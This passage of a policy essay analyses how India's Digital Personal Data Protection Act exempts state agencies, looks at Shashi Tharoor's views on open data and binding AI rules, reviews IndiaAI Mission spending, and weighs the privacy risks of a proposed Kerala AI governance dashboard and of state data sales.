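2. **Sharing.** The police write to the office asking for every pensioner's record in the district, to help them detect crime. The office can hand the records over. If she asks who has received her data, it does not have to mention the police.
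3. **The police database.** The police combine the pension records with phone and vehicle records. Since they are doing this to prevent crime, they don't have to notify her, check the data's accuracy or report a leak. They must still keep the database secure, and the Board could fine them if they failed. If they were really making a list of people who had attended a protest, the Board could also question whether the crime exemption applied.
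4. **After a notification.** The central government names the police unit as exempt on grounds of public order. The unit no longer has a security duty under the Act, and the Board can neither investigate nor fine it. If the unit passes its list to a central ministry, the ministry's use of the list is exempt too, and the clause does not limit what the ministry may use it for.

Tewari exaggerated when he said the whole government would be exempt, because even the police keep a security duty until step 4. But the police gained most of their freedom at step 3, before anyone had exempted them by name, and the notification removes the remaining outside check.

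Under Tharoor's bill, an intelligence agency would have needed an order from the commissioner to collect a person's record, and the ban on mass surveillance would probably have stopped the agency from collecting the records of everyone in a district.

### The government's defence

The government says the exemptions are limited to security, emergencies and legal process. There is a good case for each. Detectives can't ask a suspect for permission to investigate her, and a hospital can't wait for an unconscious patient to consent. The security grounds also resemble the constitution's grounds for limiting free speech, which judges have long experience of interpreting.

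But the text allows more than this defence justifies. Clause 17(5) is not limited to security, emergencies or legal process, and "any function under any law" covers most of what a government does.

Clause 17(2)(a) also does badly on the Puttaswamy test for intrusions on privacy, mainly on proportionality. The exemption meets the test's requirement of a basis in law, and its aims are mostly legitimate, but it applies to a whole agency rather than a particular operation. The same notification covers an agency's file on a bomb plot and its list of pensioners. The Act provides no safeguards once an agency is exempt.

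An exempt agency must still obey the constitution and every other statute, as the government could point out. But the interception rules offer little protection here, because the police don't need to intercept anything when another department gives them its records. The widow could ask a court to enforce her constitutional right, but only if she found out about the database.

A month before the bill's introduction, Srikrishna said that the exemptions caused him "great concern" and that the draft gave "too much margin to the government", according to IAPP's *Retired Indian Supreme Court justice has great concern over government exemptions* (2023). He also called for an independent authority. Human Rights Watch's *India Data Protection Bill Fosters State Surveillance* (2022) similarly warned that the 2022 draft would enable "unchecked state surveillance". Malhotra, a lawyer at the Internet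 Freedom Foundation, wrote in *India's new data protection law* that the Act gave the government "unfettered surveillance powers". This slightly overstates the Act's effect, since an exemption from data protection duties does not by itself authorise anyone to tap a phone.

### The right to information, and what is in force

The Act also amends the Right to Information Act 2005, which lets citizens request government records. Officials could previously withhold personal information in some circumstances, but had to consider whether the public interest justified disclosure. The new exemption covers any "information which relates to personal information", with no such condition. A separate section of the 2005 act still permits disclosure in the public interest, but its wording, that an authority "may" release the information, leaves officials more discretion.

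This amendment took effect in November 2025, when the government also issued the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. Most of the protections for citizens come later:

- **November 2025:** the legal basis for the Board, and the right to information amendment.
- **November 2026:** registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent.
- **May 2027:** consent, organisations' duties, individual rights, penalties and the section 17 exemptions.

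For 18 months, officials can refuse information requests on privacy grounds while citizens can't yet use the Act's privacy rights against anyone. The Board is also behind schedule. The Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reported that the ministry advertised for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had appointed nobody by 14 November. Consent managers have to register with the Board, and IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that an official statement that same day invited them to apply.

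The Supreme Court is hearing challenges to the law. In August 2026 Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether there can be "a blanket prohibition" on disclosing personal information or whether Parliament must take a proportionate approach, Roy reported in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*. One could ask the same question about exempting a whole agency. In October the court asked the government to respond to media companies that object to the lack of an exemption for journalism. Their counsel called this pre-censorship, Roy and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*. The companies also want the court to suspend the provisions they are challenging, and the judges set the next hearing for 17 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026).

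### Who should approve an exemption?

Tharoor and the government agree that security agencies need some exemptions, but disagree about whether the government can be trusted to exempt its own agencies or an independent body must approve each exemption.

The case for letting ministers decide on exemptions is that they see the intelligence, can act quickly and answer to voters. An independent commissioner who hears only the agency's side might also approve almost everything. Tharoor's emergency procedure largely addresses the concern about speed. The accountability argument is weak, because voters and MPs can't judge how ministers use a power if ministers don't have to explain their decisions. The experts the Supreme Court appointed to investigate Pegasus said the government had not helped them. Letting ministers decide means relying on restraint that nobody outside the government can check.

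Independent approval is the better rule, but requiring it for every collection of data, as Tharoor proposed, would be hard to manage. Independent approval matters most when an agency wants bulk records about people it does not suspect. The Board could not provide it while the government chooses the Board's members. A reform that covered only notifications under clause 17(2)(a) would not cover most of the pension example, because the police had already built their database under an exemption that requires no approval.

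## Whether India needs binding AI rules, and what the state should build

Tharoor wants strict limits on the state's use of personal data, but also wants the state to publish and use far more data than it does now. He made that case on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that the Indian government hosted in New Delhi. His session was about rules for open data, which anyone may use and which governments usually hold.

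### Open data and the "Digital Raj"

Tharoor argued that societies gain when they treat data as "shared infrastructure" and stop guarding it, according to Millennium Post's *AI Summit*. His main example was weather data, which the United States released freely and private companies used to build forecasting, logistics and insurance businesses. He added that people had used India's open data platform to track welfare coverage and expose leakages, and that public dashboards had sped up the response to Covid-19.

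A few companies, mostly American and some European, own most of the world's large cloud servers and advanced AI systems, a position Tharoor called "digital ascendancy". He said countries that give up the power to tax or regulate these companies have chosen "digital capitulation", as Indonesia and Malaysia had done in their trade agreements with the US. He wanted India to choose "digital sovereignty", the ability to run and regulate its own data, computing and AI without depending on foreign firms or states. Otherwise, he warned, India risked "subaltern status" under a new "Digital Raj", a reference to British colonial rule.

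Tharoor objected to some countries supplying raw data while others take the profits from AI, not to data crossing borders in itself. He said a regulatory framework should begin with the question "why is this data being released, for whom, and under what safeguards?" It should also require strong anonymisation and privacy protection. He warned that without safeguards, governments would release datasets that lacked context, quality control or "enforceable standards".

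Open data is harder than the weather example suggests, because welfare records, unlike temperature readings, are about people, most of them poor. And anyone can use open data, including the foreign companies that worry Tharoor. India can keep more of the gains by publishing less or by building companies and computing capacity that can compete. Tharoor doesn't want India to publish less, so his argument depends on whether it can build those companies and that capacity.

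### Light-touch or binding?

Tharoor contrasted the European Union, whose data protection and digital market rules have shaped global standards, with India, which "is putting innovation ahead of regulation". He praised India's digital public infrastructure, which consists of shared, state-backed systems such as Aadhaar for identity, UPI for payments and DigiLocker for documents. He said Europe and India were running "complementary experiments". Think Global Health similarly describes India's approach as a "fourth paradigm" of digital governance, distinct from the American and Chinese models.

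The two approaches are complementary in that they do different jobs, such as building a payment system and deciding whether a bank's AI may refuse someone a loan. That is a reason for India to do both, but it doesn't explain why innovation should come first. Europe shaped global standards because companies that want European customers have to follow its rules. If Tharoor wants India to help write the rules of "a fairer digital order", voluntary guidelines are a weak way to do it.

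Tharoor's description of India's course is close to "innovation over restraint", which the consultancy KPMG (2026) lists among the seven principles in the government's AI guidelines. He may only have been politely describing official policy at an official event. He did ask for enforceable standards for open data, and the privacy bill he drafted would have bound both companies and the state, so he accepts binding rules for data.

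His position on AI itself is much less clear. In the speech as reported, he neither called for nor opposed a dedicated AI law, and he took no specific position on deepfakes, jobs or the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. In *Changing Kerala*, Tharoor (2025) wanted the state to "slash regulations", but he was writing about business. His Congress colleague Manish Tewari was more direct in a 2023 column for the Deccan Chronicle, where he called for separate laws for different parts of digital life, including one for AI, and offered the EU as a template.

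### The government's guidelines and the deepfake rules

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI", but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that it had swung between a hands-off and a more interventionist approach since 2022. In November 2025 the IT ministry published guidelines that favoured light-touch regulation through existing laws, voluntary guidelines and self-regulation, with no dedicated AI statute for now.

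According to PIB, the government's press office, the guidelines contain the seven principles, recommendations in six areas, an action plan and practical advice for industry and regulators. They call for protections in welfare systems where automated tools influence who gets help. The advice is sensible, but officials who ignore it face no penalty.

The case for the light-touch approach is reasonable. Fraud is still a crime when the fraudster uses AI. Parliament is also slow. India's data protection law took five years from first draft to enactment, and its main duties still don't apply. A detailed AI statute on the same timetable could be out of date before it took effect. Even the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act.

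The government has moved furthest from this approach on deepfakes. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha that India needed strict legal measures against them, according to The Week's *I&B minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls AI deepfakes, fake news a threat* (2025). Amended rules for online platforms took effect on 20 February 2026, the day Tharoor spoke. They require platforms to label AI-generated media and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. In August, The Week (2026) reported that Tharoor's old committee, now under Nishikant Dubey, had welcomed draft amendments that would give platforms more responsibility and urged the government to bring them to Parliament soon.

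Some critics think this is the wrong kind of regulation. The Pioneer's *Sovereign Confusion* argues that India already regulates AI through "backdoors and stop-gap rules" that burden innovators without protecting citizens. The deepfake rules do give some protection to a person whose face appears in a fake video, but none to a job applicant rejected by a hiring system.

### The case for an AI law

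The Tribune's *Can Indian laws tame AI before it governs us?* notes that AI already influences who gets hired, who gets credit and whom the authorities watch, and invokes the Puttaswamy privacy judgment to argue that India urgently needs binding regulation. In *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) want comprehensive legislation that puts workers and resilience to geopolitical shocks ahead of innovation alone. They think the government has recently begun to accept that it can't leave regulation to industry.

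Suppose a bank uses an AI model to reject a woman's loan application. Once the DPDP Act is fully in force, she may be able to see and correct the data the bank holds about her. The Act gives her no right to an explanation of the decision or to a review by a person. The voluntary guidelines recommend that AI systems be explainable, but the bank can ignore that recommendation.

This supports binding duties for decisions about jobs, credit, welfare and policing. It supports a single comprehensive law less strongly, since the banking regulator could require explanations from lenders without waiting for Parliament. A comprehensive law could also repeat the main fault of the DPDP Act by exempting the government. Given what Tharoor has said about surveillance, he should care more about whether AI rules bind the state than whether they are all in one law.

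### What the IndiaAI Mission has bought

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore, then about $1.25 billion. Tharoor and the government wanted much the same thing from it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 4* (2024) quotes Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, as saying, "We are determined that we must have our own sovereign AI." He did not think an AI industry driven by Google, Meta and Indian companies was enough.

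Computing received the largest share, Rs 4,563 crore or 44 per cent, which fits Tharoor's view of where India is weak. By early 2026 the Mission was offering Indian researchers and start-ups subsidised access to more than 38,000 AI chips. But India still depends on foreign suppliers, because American companies such as Nvidia design most of those chips and the US government can restrict their export.

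The government has also spent the money slowly. Its budget papers show an allocation of Rs 552 crore for 2024–25, later cut to Rs 173 crore, and one of Rs 2,000 crore for 2025–26, later cut to Rs 800 crore. The allocation for 2026–27 is Rs 1,000 crore. The reduced figures are estimates, not final accounts, but they suggest that the Mission spent less than a tenth of its total budget in its first two financial years.

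In December 2024, the ministry was still consulting on how to finance start-ups, according to an official answer published by the Rajya Sabha (2024). By July 2026, the government had approved 58 AI centres of excellence and 543 data and AI labs, identified 762 uses for AI across 62 ministries, and awarded 686 fellowships, according to a minister's statement to Parliament reported in ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Most of these are approvals and ideas, so they are little evidence of how much working AI India now has.

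Tharoor had asked countries to invest in "regulatory capacity" as well as infrastructure. About Rs 20 crore of the Mission's original budget, or 0.2 per cent, was for safe and trusted AI. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and was still setting it up in July 2026.

These figures support Tharoor's worry about dependence better than his claim that India is shaping the digital future "as an architect". Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more on capital investment in an average week of 2025 than the Mission's five-year budget. India won't match that spending, but it may not need to, because running public services in Indian languages takes far less computing power than building the world's best model, and writing rules for foreign companies takes hardly any.

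The central government is also moving its own data off foreign servers and cloud services, as the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam's *ഡാറ്റാ പ്രൊട്ടക്ഷൻ ആക്ട്* (2026) reported in October. This should reduce the risk that a foreign company or government reads the data or cuts off access to it, but it doesn't protect Indians from their own government.

### A dashboard for Kerala

In August 2026 Tharoor proposed a system that would raise that problem. The Congress-led United Democratic Front (UDF) had just taken power in his home state of Kerala, which became the first Indian state with a separate AI department, according to Onmanorama (2026). In the plan, which Business Today's *‘Digital nervous system’* (2026) reported on 8 August, Tharoor argued that Kerala's departments work with fragmented data and late reports, and make decisions in isolation.

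SuperKalam, an exam-preparation site, summarises an article that makes the same argument. It doesn't name the author, but the match with Business Today's report makes Tharoor very likely. In this version, Kerala would build an AI-powered dashboard that joins live data from every department, public utility and local body. The software would predict problems and flag anomalies for officials to act on. Much of this would not require records about named people:

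| Live data | What officials would learn | Are named records necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital capacity and disease reports | Which hospitals may soon be overloaded | Mostly not; counts would do |
| Electricity generation, losses and subsidies | Where supply or subsidy is going astray | Only to check individual subsidies |
| Public projects and local spending | Which projects are late or over budget | Rarely |
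| Treasury cash and commitments | Whether the state can pay its bills | No |
| Welfare lists | Who is on a list twice, and who is wrongly missing | Yes |

Better data could prevent the most obvious waste in welfare. According to Governance Now's *India’s states hold the data* (2026), the government told Parliament in 2021 that PM-KISAN, a national payment scheme for farmers, had paid Rs 2,992 crore to more than 4.2 million ineligible people. That is about Rs 7,000 each. A system that compared records before each payment might have caught many of them.

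It might also have stopped payments to people who qualified. If a pensioner's name has one spelling on the welfare list and another on her identity record, software may flag her as a fraud. Joining databases spreads such errors faster unless somebody corrects the records first. Joseph C. Mathew, a former IT adviser to a Kerala chief minister, says in South First's *Kerala’s AI-driven governance and data policy spark privacy concerns* (2026) that a model trained on records that reflect old prejudices may repeat them "under the appearance of objective machine analysis".

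Kerala was already moving in this direction. Four days before Business Today's report, The Pioneer's *Kerala unveils AI-led governance overhaul to streamline administration, speed up public services* (2026) described new registers of public projects and assets, and a plan to let residents submit each document only once, through DigiLocker. Kerala Kaumudi's *Reforming state governance* (2026) reported that the state's chief secretary had ordered departments to use AI to support officials in tasks such as drafting notes and finding past orders. In November the chief minister, V.D. Satheesan, said work had begun on dashboards in his office, according to the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), though nothing shows that he got the idea from Tharoor.

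### Selling the state's data

Kerala also has a draft policy that would let departments sell anonymised "internal data" to private buyers with a central committee's approval. The previous, left-wing government wrote it, and it became public in May 2026. Kerala Kaumudi's *Kerala unveils draft data policy* (2026) reported that prices would only recover costs, and that the draft also provides for chief data officers, encryption and audit trails. In June the new government had not decided whether to adopt the policy. It appears to have adopted it by October, when Tamil Murasu's *கேரள தரவுக் கொள்கை* (2026) reported on the sale of government data to private companies.

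The most serious objection is that anonymisation may fail. Suppose a department removes the names from a pension file but leaves in each person's village, age and type of pension. If only one 75-year-old in a village draws a widow's pension, a buyer can find her name on the electoral roll. An IT expert associated with Cyberdome, the Kerala police's cyber security centre, told South First that cross-linking datasets with machine learning makes this much easier, and that "true anonymisation is becoming increasingly difficult to guarantee." Tharoor's framework for open data also relies on strong anonymisation, so it has the same problem even if nobody pays for the data.

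The expert also feared that departments would collect more detail than they need because detailed data sells for more. Charging only enough to recover costs weakens that incentive, provided somebody checks the costs. Mathew objected to the sales on principle, because people give the state information for one service and the state should not use it for anything else. Applied strictly, this principle would also rule out some of the research on welfare coverage that Tharoor praises. A narrower rule would let departments publish statistics and let researchers work with detailed records under supervision, but not take copies away.

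### Would the safeguards hold?

SuperKalam's summary lists several safeguards for the dashboard and calls "legal and institutional guardrails" mandatory. The state would own the data and obey India's data protection laws. Citizens or auditors could examine how the algorithms work, and officials would have to keep the AI's alerts auditable.

State ownership of data mainly protects people from contractors. This is a current concern in Kerala, where a deal to share Covid patients' data with the American software company Sprinklr caused a long political row. But state ownership does not limit what the state itself does with the data. The draft data policy also keeps ownership with the state and allows data sales.

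Complying with data protection law adds little protection where the law exempts the state. Even when the DPDP Act is fully in force, the police will be able to ask a department for its welfare records, as in the pension example. A dashboard that joined every department would make such requests far more useful to the police, who could get a person's pension, electricity and hospital records from one place. *E-Governance and Smart Policing in Kerala, India* (Varghese, 2024) describes digital policing as a key part of the state's plan to build algorithms into everyday services, so the police are unlikely to stay outside the system.

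Transparency and audits are more promising because Kerala could require them itself, without depending on the DPDP Act. An audit could show that the software wrongly flagged a group of pensioners, but it would help them only if they heard about it and could challenge the decision before their payments stopped. The listed safeguards include neither that right nor an independent body to decide who may search the records. Tharoor's own privacy bill would have created such a body for intelligence agencies, so the dashboard plan, as summarised, would provide less protection than he once wanted to write into law.

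Kerala could fix much of this without waiting for the central government to act. An exemption from the DPDP Act does not stop a state from accepting stricter duties than the Act imposes. The dashboard could receive only totals from hospitals, utilities and the treasury. Each welfare department could keep its own list of names and run specific, logged checks against other records. A state law could require independent approval before the police search those lists in bulk. Satheesan belongs to Tharoor's party, so Tharoor can press for these limits without having to persuade the BJP.
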